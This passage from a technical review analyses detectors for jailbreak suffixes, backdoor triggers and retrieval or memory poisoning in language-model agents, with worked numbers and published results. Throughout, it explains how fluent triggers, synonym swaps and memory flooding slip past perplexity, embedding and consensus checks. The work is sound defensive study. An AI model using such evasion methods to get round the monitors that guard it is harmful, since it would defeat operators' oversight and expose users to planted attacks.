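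$$\tau(N)=\exp\Big(3.0+2\cdot\frac{3}{\sqrt{N}}\Big).$$

This gives a perplexity of 134 for 10 tokens, 44 for 60 and 27 for 420. Adding a 20-token trigger averaging 6 nats per token to a 40-token request gives a combined perplexity of 55. A threshold suited to 60 tokens catches this, but a fixed threshold of 134, chosen to avoid flagging short messages, does not.

Alon and Kamfonas added length as a second signal for a similar reason. A threshold on perplexity alone raised too many false alarms, so they trained a classifier on perplexity and token count. Such a classifier can learn a sliding threshold like the one above. It may also learn that the attacks in its training data have similar lengths, which helps only until attackers change the length.

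A perplexity filter that adjusts its threshold for length can still miss a trigger diluted by the surrounding text. When the same 20-token trigger is placed in a 400-token email, the perplexity is 23, below the threshold of 27 for that length.

### Taking the worst window

A windowed filter avoids dilution by sliding a window of $w$ tokens along the text and keeping the highest average:

$$S_w(x)=\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

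If a ten-token window covers five gibberish tokens at 9 nats each and five ordinary ones at 3 nats each, it averages 6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 403, however long the rest of the email is.

This rule is more likely to flag long harmless texts than short ones, because each window is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary ten-token windows exceed the threshold. If we count only windows that don't overlap and treat them as independent, a 400-token email has 40 windows and a 3.9% risk of a false alarm, while a 4,000-token document has a 33% risk. An operator who filters both customers' messages and retrieved documents therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

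Short windows also make harmless but unusual text more likely to be flagged. Shi and colleagues, who considered both kinds of filter for Gemini, warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A tracking link in a refund request, for example, can fill most of a ten-token window.

Perplexity filters worked better against attacks that produce unreadable text. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against Beam Search, which produces unreadable tokens, and badly against Actor Critic, whose text people can read.

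Shi and colleagues add that a perplexity filter may need almost no extra computation, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. This is true only if the operator scores text with the served model. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers usually measure perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use a separate strong model. If the served model also does the scoring, an attacker who has a copy of it can compute the filter's score exactly.

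### Deleting one word at a time

ONION, the filter that deletes each word in turn, compares the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text with the perplexity $p_i$ after deleting word $i$. It removes the word for good if

$$s_i=p_0-p_i>t.$$

The default threshold $t$ is zero, so ONION removes any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all.

Take a refund request that contains the rare token "cf" and has a perplexity of 60. If deleting "cf" brings the perplexity down to 25, the token scores 35 and ONION removes it. Suppose the request instead contains "as my neighbour suggested" and has a perplexity of 24. Deleting "neighbour" leaves "as my suggested", which might raise the perplexity to 31. The word then scores −7 and stays. Deleting all four words together might well make the request more fluent, but ONION never tries that. (It would be expensive. A 40-word request needs 41 perplexity calculations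 when ONION deletes single words, and about 820 if it also tries every run of neighbouring words.)

The score is a difference between two perplexities, so a given threshold is stricter for some texts than for others. A deletion that lowers the average surprise by 0.1 nats scores about 2 in a text with a perplexity of 20 and about 48 in one with a perplexity of 500.

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on the kind of trigger that should be hardest for it to detect. The researchers planted backdoors in robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each trigger is an ordinary opening phrase. For example, "Based on the task description" makes the robot close its gripper to one side of the object. GPT-5.4 wrote candidate phrases to suit each instruction, and the researchers kept those with the lowest perplexity.

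A whole-input filter would have very little signal to detect here. The triggers raised the average surprise of the instructions by at most 0.24 nats, and one of them lowered it slightly in two of the four groups of tasks. The groups themselves differed by more than that. Clean instructions in one group had an average perplexity of 42.1, while triggered instructions in the other three averaged at most 31.7. A threshold low enough to catch those triggers would block most of the clean instructions in the first group.

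ONION did little better. Liu and colleagues tested it on 37 clean and 148 triggered instructions, and counted a trigger as detected if ONION deleted at least one word of it.

| Threshold $t$ | Clean instructions altered | Triggers that lost a word | Triggered instructions that lost other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.6% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 0 (default) | 78.4% | 2.7% | 87.8% |
| −1 | 86.5% | 16.2% | 90.5% |
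| −3 | 94.6% | 43.9% | 95.9% |
| −5 | 94.6% | 56.8% | 98.6% |

At its default threshold, ONION altered 4 of the 148 triggers and 29 of the 37 clean instructions. With a negative threshold, it alters more of the triggers because it also removes words that help the text read well.

Even the 56.8% is no better than chance. One example in the paper is a 22-word instruction with a four-word trigger. Deleting four words at random would remove at least one trigger word 58% of the time, and at this threshold ONION deleted an average of 4.6 tokens from each triggered instruction. At the default threshold it deleted 1.8, and random deletion would have hit the trigger roughly 20% to 30% of the time instead of 2.7%. So at the default, ONION deleted task words in preference to trigger words.

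Results also varied widely between triggers. At the strictest threshold, ONION deleted at least one word from 36 of 37 copies of each of two triggers, from 12 copies of another and from none of "From the robot's perspective,". It is also unclear whether losing a word would disable a trigger. ONION did not remove a whole trigger at any threshold, and in a separate test, replacing one word of each trigger with a synonym lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

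An operator could treat any deletion by ONION as an alarm. At the default threshold, that alarm would go off for 78% of clean instructions and about 90% of triggered ones, so it would barely separate the two. And if ONION passes on its edited text, as it is meant to, the robot may receive an instruction without the word that identifies which bowl to pick up.

ONION remains effective against rare-word triggers, so an operator who expects crude triggers gets some benefit from running it. It offers little protection against a phrase chosen for its fluency.

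### Fluent jailbreaks and confidence triggers

Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared, collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and Discord. The prompts use role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios in fluent English, with no separate string for a filter to isolate. The researchers tested them on six open models at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of these, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

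The 3,000 records provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. A text that passes the strictest of the five thresholds also passes the other four. If one scoring model computed all the perplexities, the choice of model under attack didn't affect the filter either, which leaves 100 separate observations. Zero detections in 100 observations is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, which is still very low.

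A bigger problem is that the audit gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, we can't tell whether a filter that never fires is facing attacks that look like benign text or has its threshold set too high. Pratap and colleagues say that their prompts' perplexity is at or below the ordinary range, but they publish no perplexities for ordinary prompts. Their claim is plausible, because AutoDAN's triggers scored far below ordinary prompts on one model.

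The paper describes a filter based on whole-input perplexity, with a threshold near 1,000, but its experiments used a "token-ratio detector" over ten-token windows with thresholds from 2 to 10. A token-ratio rule "filtered" another 803 records even though none had a score above the threshold, and the paper doesn't explain what that means. With the filter on, attack success fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4. A filter that never flags an input can't cause either change, so the unexplained rule must have had an effect or the results vary a good deal from run to run.

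Pratap and colleagues blame the way people deploy the filter more than its design. Alon and Kamfonas had said that their method fails on human-written prompts.

Optimised triggers can also pass a perplexity filter when the search favours natural wording. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for triggers that make a model report less confidence in its answers. One version of their attack builds a list of words about uncertainty without rewarding fluency. Another adapts AutoDAN (Liu et al., 2023) and has GPT-4 rephrase the candidates. They tested a perplexity filter on the rephrased triggers, which they expected to be harder to catch, and in most cases the majority passed. They counted only queries in which the trigger had lowered the model's confidence, so the queries that passed were successful attacks.

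The rephrased triggers avoided the filter but were less effective than the word lists on Llama 3 8B. They lowered the model's reported confidence by 3.4 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the word lists. On GPT-3.5 they were more effective, lowering reported confidence by 6.7 points compared with 1.6.

### Choosing a threshold and a scoring model

Operators usually set the threshold by scoring a sample of benign texts and deciding how many of them they are willing to flag. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a filter with ten-token windows and a threshold that flags at most 5% of the responses from an unattacked model. Jain and colleagues instead used the highest perplexity in their sample as the threshold. That threshold depends on a single text and tends to rise as the sample grows. A percentile is more stable but needs a large sample for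 a low false-alarm rate. With 1,000 benign texts, a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate also depends on one text.

The resulting false-alarm rate holds only for texts like those in the sample. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences* sets the threshold on the test responses, so the rate is guaranteed to be correct for those responses. The refund shop would have to set its threshold on last month's requests, and the rate would hold only if next month's were similar. Requests to a new Finnish branch would not be similar. The limit that Boreiko and colleagues tested passed nearly all requests in English but rejected most of the same requests in Finnish.

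Changing the scoring model can matter as much. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that measures how perplexity changes when the words are shuffled. The detector's false-alarm rate was 6.1 percentage points higher with GPT-2 as the scoring model than with GPT-Neo. Accuracy also fell on deliberately altered texts and especially on languages other than English, which the paper attributes to GPT-2's smaller and mostly English training data. The effect may be larger or smaller for a filter that looks for triggers. But researchers often use GPT-2 to score triggers too, as Chen and colleagues did for AgentPoison, so some published false-alarm rates are probably higher than a newer model would give.

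A better scoring model should help most by reducing false alarms on harmless text that an older model gives high perplexity, such as Finnish or program code. It will also give fluent triggers lower perplexity, so there is no reason to expect it to catch more of them.

### Honest text that scores high, odd text that scores low

A single spelling mistake can trigger a perplexity filter. The review "This film is goodd" has a GPT-2 perplexity above 884, the threshold Zhu and colleagues used. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* also reports that attacks that change characters produce higher perplexity than attacks that replace whole tokens.

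Technical terms, slang and names also cause false alarms, because they were rare in the scoring model's training data or are hard to predict from context. Order numbers are close to random by design, and every refund request has to contain one. Operators can reduce these false alarms by removing order numbers and links before scoring the text, or by setting separate thresholds for code and for each language. However, each exemption gives attackers a place to put high-perplexity text, unless another check covers what the filter skips.

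Low perplexity does not guarantee that text reads naturally in context. After a phrase has appeared three times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to a fourth. Suppose a five-token phrase has an average loss of 4 nats per token when it first appears and 0.3 nats per token in each of nine repeats. The ten copies together have a perplexity of about 2, a tenth that of an ordinary refund request, even though no customer would write them. A passage that the scoring model has memorised, such as a well-known software licence, also has very low perplexity wherever someone pastes it.

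Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a sentence fits its context. A change of subject makes the first few words harder to predict, but the rest of the sentence is as predictable as it would be anywhere else. In a long query, those few words hardly affect the average.

A lower limit on perplexity would catch repetition and perhaps some of AutoDAN's triggers. It would also flag standard complaint letters that customers paste in.

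### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a service receives one million queries, 100 of which contain a trigger. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean queries, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of queries contains a trigger, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

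$$\Pr(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With 100 triggers per million queries and a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate makes this difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

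For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless query in 11,000. The perplexity filters in the tests by Jain, Zhu and their colleagues had false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also lowers detection, so a real filter would not maintain 90% detection at the lowest false-alarm rates in the table.

If the service blocks every flagged query, it turns away 111 honest users for each attack it stops. Blocking also shows the attacker which wordings fail, and the attacker can keep trying until one passes.

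The same filter is more useful if flagged queries are sent to a further check. An alarm raises the chance that a query contains a trigger from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112, and the further check handles only 1% of the traffic. That is still too much for people to review, since 10,089 queries at two minutes each would take 336 hours. Shi and colleagues mention applying other defences to high-perplexity prompts instead of refusing them. The refund shop could let its agent answer a flagged request but require a member of staff to approve any payment. An honest customer with unusual wording would then wait a little longer but still be served.

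The further check adds less if its errors overlap with the filter's. If it also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the filter's, it leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Another perplexity score from a similar model would probably flag the same typos and order numbers. If it flagged half of the filter's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain.

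Further checks on flagged queries don't help with triggers that the filter passes. If a filter flags 2% of fluent triggers, 98 of every 100 queries containing one never reach the further check. An operator who worries about fluent triggers has to select some queries for checking in another way, such as by the size of the refund or at random.

The further check also needs information beyond the wording. In the TrapVLA tests, Liu and colleagues gave each of 185 instructions to Codex, a coding agent running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and told it to judge from the instruction alone whether someone had maliciously modified it. Codex called all 185 clean, including the 148 that contained a trigger.

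## What other traces does a fluent trigger leave?

Codex saw only the wording of the TrapVLA instructions, and it missed every trigger. A trigger can also leave traces outside the wording. It may change how uncertain a language model is from one token to the next, give the text an unusual embedding, or make the model's output strangely rigid. Detectors for these traces usually need more access to the system than a perplexity filter does, and researchers have mostly tested them on attacks designed with other defences in mind.

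### Uncertainty that keeps rising

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector that follows a model's uncertainty through a prompt. Before each token, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H_t=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

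is the surprise that the model expects on average. Perplexity depends on which token came next, whereas entropy depends on how many tokens could plausibly have come next.

A fluent attack can have low perplexity and still have high entropy. AutoDAN's search, for example, gains most at high-entropy positions, where many tokens would look natural. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect entropy to rise where an optimised suffix begins, for a similar reason.

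The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. It uses the median entropy $\hat\mu$ of the system prompt's tokens and a measure of spread $\hat\sigma$, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from $\hat\mu$. (The constant makes $\hat\sigma$ match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.) It then standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message and keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

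$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k).$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The constant $k$ makes the detector less sensitive to small rises, and it is zero in the main tests. The last point where $W_t$ was zero is an estimate of where the suffix started.

Suppose the system prompt has five tokens with entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 nats. The median is 2.0, the median distance from it is 0.5, and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.74. A refund request then arrives with four ordinary tokens followed by a five-token trigger:

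| Token | Entropy (nats) | Standardised | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 5 (trigger starts) | 3.1 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 1.89 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 6.88 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off at token 8 and puts the start of the trigger at token 5. Token 2 is about as uncertain as the trigger's tokens, but the sum drops back to zero right after it.

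Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 43.9 to illustrate the detector on LLaMA-2-7B. At the example's rate of about 1.4 per token, the sum would take 32 tokens to reach that threshold. For the sum to reach it in five tokens, the trigger's entropy would have to average about 8.5 nats, as if the model were choosing among some 5,000 equally likely tokens each time. The detector suits long jailbreak suffixes but would almost certainly miss a phrase as short as AgentPoison's "mitchell stadiums".

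#### The benchmark

The benchmark contains 1,012 harmful requests with optimised suffixes: 200 from GCG, 200 from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, 200 from a version of the other AutoDAN, 100 from BEAST and 312 from AdvPrompter, which trains a small language model to write suffixes. It also contains 1,012 benign prompts, made up of questions in several languages and general instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these to match the spread of perplexities in the fluent attacks, so a whole-input perplexity filter was bound to do badly.

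AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. On a benchmark that is half attacks, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. Whole-input perplexity had an F1 no higher than that on any model, and its AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.46.

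| Model | Best windowed perplexity filter: F1 | Entropy detector: F1 | Best windowed perplexity filter: AUROC | Entropy detector: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

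The gains on the LLaMA models look solid. On the other four models, they are small compared with the variation between test splits. The entropy detector's F1 on those models had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across splits.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude that accumulating evidence matters more than which signal the detector accumulates. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum of token surprise gave an F1 of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.92, better than the same kind of sum using entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. An operator who already runs a perplexity filter could therefore get much of the benefit by adding up sustained surprise instead of scoring the worst window.

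The false-alarm rate is high. On LLaMA-2-7B, 20.5% of alarms came from benign prompts at the threshold with the best F1 (0.82). These figures imply a detection rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 22%. At that rate, the refund shop would flag about 2,200 of its 10,000 daily requests. In a separate test with three kinds of attack, the detector caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of benign prompts, compared with 82% and 37% for a windowed filter.

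The entropy detector raises fewer false alarms than the windowed filter when benign text is hard to predict. Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the separate test with benign prompts whose perplexity was about three times that of the attacks, and retuned both detectors. The entropy detector flagged 18% of the benign prompts, while the windowed filter flagged 99%. The test left out Finnish and Swahili because of how the models tokenise them, so it doesn't show how either detector would perform at the shop's Finnish branch.

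#### Different attacks and unseen ones

The running sum rises abruptly for GCG's gibberish but more slowly for AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, where it also varies more from prompt to prompt. A short fluent suffix may therefore end before the sum reaches the threshold.

To see how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the threshold without one family and then tested on that family. With all five families in rotation, the average F1 was 0.47 for the entropy detector and 0.48 for the windowed filter. Much of the fall from around 0.8 has to do with the mix of prompts. A detector with an 84% detection rate and a 22% false-alarm rate gets an F1 of only 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. But the entropy detector's lead over the windowed filter disappeared too. (The comparison favours the windowed filter somewhat, since it got whichever window length turned out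 best in each test. A more sensitive setting of $k$ put the entropy detector ahead by 0.02 to 0.03.)

The detector adds almost no computation if the operator's own model is already processing the prompt, but it needs that model's full token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It may be most useful for deciding which prompts to send to a check that takes more computation. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only the suspicious ones to Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. This avoided 42.2% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and lowered the detection rate from 85% to 82%. The best windowed filter avoided only 18.2% of the calls.

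All the attacks in these tests appended a suffix to a request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work triggers at the start of a prompt and text inside retrieved documents. A jailbreak written as one continuous story, like those that Pratap and colleagues collected, has no point where ordinary text ends and the attack begins, so there may be no change to detect. The benchmark matched the prompts on perplexity but not on length, and the running sum can grow larger over a longer prompt.

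### Predictable text that makes little sense

A person would immediately notice some low-perplexity attacks. BEAST's poisoned documents, for example, repeat a product's name every few words. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate each text's readability from 0 to 5 and rejected any that scored below 2. This check caught 81.8% of the poisoned documents, compared with 40.0% for a perplexity filter. It also caught 45% of BEAST's jailbreak prompts, all of which had passed the perplexity filter.

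The two checks had different false-alarm rates, about 3% of real documents for the readability cut-off and 1% for the perplexity threshold. A looser perplexity threshold would have narrowed the gap, but the tests don't show by how much.

GPT-4o gave lower scores than people did. Zhang and colleagues generated texts at several levels of readability and had both GPT-4o and three students rate them on the same scale. At one level, the texts averaged 2.10 from GPT-4o, just above the cut-off, and 3.92 from the students. A model used as a judge may therefore reject text that a human reviewer would accept, while still passing nearly all real documents.

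The judge needs only the text, but each check requires a call to a large model. This is practical for stored documents, which an operator can check once on arrival, but less so for queries, since every new one needs a check. The judge also works poorly on inputs that are unreadable even when clean. A strict judge might reject the clean queries in AgentPoison's driving test, which are mostly numbers.

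Text that Zhang and colleagues optimised for readability largely passed the check.

### Being easy to retrieve can make poison easy to find

Making a trigger distinctive to a retriever may also make it distinctive to a defender. AgentPoison's search pulls texts containing the trigger close together in embedding space and away from all other texts. A defender with the same encoder could look for a small, tight group of records far from the others, and natural wording would not hide that group.

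*TrustRAG* (2025) applies this idea to the documents a system has just retrieved. It sorts their embeddings into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group centre, and treats a suspiciously dense group as possibly malicious. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) looks for groups across the whole collection before retrieval and drops documents that lie too close to a group's centre, on the assumption that poisoned documents aimed at the same query tend to share phrases or a template.

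Honest documents can also share a template. The refund shop's memory probably contains hundreds of near-identical requests about late parcels, and a density filter could remove the cases the agent needs most often. There is also no cluster to detect if the attacker plants only one record, which was often enough for AgentPoison.

#### Checking the words that cause retrieval

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* that embeddings alone are a weak basis for filtering, because a poisoned document and a genuinely relevant one both lie close to the query. Their method, GMTP, uses the retriever to find the words that matter most and checks whether those words fit the text around them.

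For each retrieved document $d$ and query $q$, GMTP measures how strongly each token $t$ affects the similarity score. With $e_t$ as the vector that represents the token inside the encoder, the measure is

$$g_t=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,d)\big\rVert_2 .$$

GMTP selects up to ten tokens with above-average values and hides each in turn from BERT, which can predict a missing word from the text on both sides. It then averages the probabilities of the five tokens that BERT found hardest to recover, and removes the document if that average is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant documents. For example, if the usual value were 0.40, the cut-off would be 0.04. GMTP would then remove a document whose five hardest tokens averaged 0.01, even if the rest of it was flawless.

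Like a windowed perplexity filter, GMTP avoids dilution, but it concentrates on the words that got the document retrieved.

Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with TrustRAG on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five documents for each target question. The table gives results on three question-answering collections.

| Collection | Measure | No defence | TrustRAG | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Attack success | 80.0% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
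| Natural Questions | Accuracy with no attack | 59.5% | 36.0% | 56.5% |
| HotpotQA | Attack success | 89.5% | 16.5% | 7.5% |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy with no attack | 34.5% | 24.0% | 35.5% |
| MS MARCO | Attack success | 72.5% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| MS MARCO | Accuracy with no attack | 45.0% | 25.5% | 43.0% |

TrustRAG stopped most of the attacks but also lost up to two-fifths of the correct answers. The clustering may not account for the whole loss, because TrustRAG also has the language model compare the documents with its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

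PoisonedRAG's documents are easy to detect by other means, as a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of them. Fluent documents made with Adversarial Decoding, the method of Zhang and colleagues, were harder for the perplexity filter to catch. It removed 54.8% of them on Natural Questions, 61.7% on HotpotQA and 21.0% on MS MARCO, while GMTP removed all of them on all three datasets. A filter based on the length of the embedding vector removed almost none.

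That perfect score comes from only five fluent documents, which Kim and colleagues made for a single trigger word, "iPhone", with the same blunt instruction to refuse to answer. With no defence, these documents succeeded only 9.5% to 20.5% of the time. The result is good evidence that looking at the right words can reveal poison that an average hides, but weak evidence of how often GMTP would catch a wider range of fluent documents.

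GMTP can also remove useful documents. In the tests with fluent poison, a standard score for how well relevant documents rank fell from 0.171 to 0.114 on MS MARCO with no poison present. It fell by 7% and 13% on the other two collections, but rose on those two in the PoisonedRAG tests, so the size of the loss is uncertain. GMTP also needs access to the encoder's gradients, which rules out many commercial embedding services. With ten retrieved documents, it may run BERT up to 100 times per query, though BERT is far smaller than the models that write the answers.

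#### When less detectable means less retrievable

MEMSAD, the detector that Gowda built alongside the AgentPoison re-test, checks records before they enter an agent's memory. It compares each new record $c$ with the set $\mathcal{H}$ of recent queries and scores it by its closest match:

$$s(c)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{H}}\;\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big).$$

A record is suspicious if its score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for trusted records. If trusted records average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a limit of two standard deviations puts the cutoff at 0.56. A poisoned record with a similarity of 0.78 to a query would be well above the cutoff.

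The retriever uses the same similarity to rank records. Gowda proves that any small movement of the record's embedding that lowers the detector's score also lowers its similarity to the closest query. An attacker who moves the record below 0.56 to avoid detection makes it less likely that the agent will retrieve it. (The version that Gowda recommends also averages in the similarity to all recent queries. That helps against attacks on many queries at once but weakens the guarantee.)

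The proof covers small continuous movements, but text changes in discrete steps. Gowda found that replacing words with synonyms could evade the detector with almost no loss of retrieval. A combination of defences caught every poisoned record in the main tests with no false alarms, but none of the embedding-based defences eliminated the weakness to synonym replacement.

The theory also assumes that the query under attack resembles recent queries. This assumption suits attacks on common questions better than it suits AgentPoison, which searches for triggers that make queries unlike all others. If nobody has used the trigger yet, a poisoned record might not be especially close to any past query. Conversely, a genuine, useful record would score high if it closely matched a frequent refund request.

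### What retrieved text does to the model

*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's internal activations as it answers. The operator poisons a test system on purpose, records the activations when the model gives wrong answers, and trains a classifier to tell them from the activations behind normal answers. The wording of the poisoned text matters only through its effect on the model. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals and plenty of realistic attacks to train on. A classifier trained on planted false facts may not recognise a poisoned record that is a genuine past decision, like those AgentPoison used for the driving agent.

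A-MemGuard compares the records with each other. The agent reasons separately from each retrieved memory and discards those whose reasoning departs from the consensus, according to Liu and colleagues' 2026 work on memory repair. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson for later decisions. If four past cases lead the refund agent to ask for the goods back and one leads it to pay at once, the one that differs is suspect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces the number of requests the system can handle by about 15%.

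This works only if the poisoned records are in the minority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attack floods the memory with consistent forged records, because the forgeries become the consensus. AgentPoison may create the same problem without flooding the memory. In most of its driving tests, every record the agent fetched was poisoned, so there was no genuine record to compare them with. There is also no consensus when the agent retrieves only one record. In that case, the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check and doesn't count the record as safe.

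A consensus check can also raise false alarms over legitimate disagreement. The refund shop may have one past case that rightly made an exception for a faulty heater, and the check could discard that case when it is needed for another faulty heater.

### Rewording the input and comparing the answers

A defender can also change the input slightly and check whether the answer changes. The refund shop could run each request twice, once as written and once after another model has reworded it, and compare the two decisions before paying. If the rewording drops "as my neighbour suggested" and the decision changes from refund to refusal, the phrase had more influence than it should.

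The comparison works only if the rewording disables the trigger. Rewording stopped most of AgentPoison's attacks on the health-record agent but few of those on the driving agent. A trigger that depends on meaning, sentence structure or a loose set of words can survive rewording.

An answer that does not change can also reveal a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence, RAP, which perturbs the input and measures how robust the model's prediction is. A planted trigger tends to override the rest of the text, so the model may stick to the attacker's answer when an ordinary prediction would weaken. A changed answer is therefore suspicious if the rewording removed the trigger, and an unusually stable answer is suspicious if the trigger stayed in, but the operator doesn't know which has happened.

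Rewording needs no access to the model's internals, but it more than doubles the computation because the system has to produce the new text and then answer it. An agent must also wait for both results before acting. RAP needs the model's full output probabilities.

The number of false alarms depends on how often the agent changes its decision when an honest request is reworded. If the refund agent does so for 4% of honest requests, the shop gets about 400 false alarms a day. Borderline requests will cause most of them. For longer answers, two harmless responses will nearly always differ in wording, so a person or a program has to judge whether they differ in substance.

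ONION can serve as a check of this kind. Wang and colleagues deleted the words ONION found suspicious and counted a detection if the backdoored model then stopped producing the attacker's output. On three datasets, this caught an average of only 3.9%, 19.5% and 5.1% of triggered inputs. Even rare-word triggers often got through, with detection rates on one dataset ranging from 3.6% to 65.8% depending on the output the attacker had chosen. ONION never receives that output, so the variation probably comes from how each backdoored model responds to the remaining words. A filter that finds rare words in film reviews may therefore not disable them in a chatbot.

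### Answers that are too certain

ConfGuard monitors the model's confidence as it generates text and doesn't inspect the input. If an attacker puts the same target sentence in 1,000 of 10,000 training examples, and the victim trains on the data three times, training repeats that sentence 3,000 times and each clean answer only three times. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoored model then produces the target sentence with very high confidence from one token to the next, whereas ordinary answers contain points where the model could continue in several ways.

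The detector counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99 and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten. Any other token resets the count. Wang and colleagues compared it with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. The attacker wanted the model to output a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Each cell for the three datasets gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, averaged over the five triggers.

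| Defence | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on the input | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% | 7.33 s |
| ONION, comparing outputs | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 10.94 s |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 13.12 s |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 5.44 s |

CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model and replaces tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the two. The second model must be free of the backdoor and use the same vocabulary. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some commercial services provide.

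The results barely depended on how natural the trigger was. ConfGuard's detection rate was at least 93% for every trigger in these tests, because fluent triggers and rare words both made the model output the same over-learned sentence. Wang and colleagues counted a triggered input only if the output contained the whole target, so the rates cover only successful attacks.

The false alarm rate was less predictable, reaching 60.1% for one combination of trigger and target with Qwen2.5-7B on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions and therefore gave its answers high probabilities. The refund shop could also get false alarms if its agent ends every message with a standard paragraph on delivery times. The model would give each word a probability close to 1, so the paragraph would look like a planted sentence.

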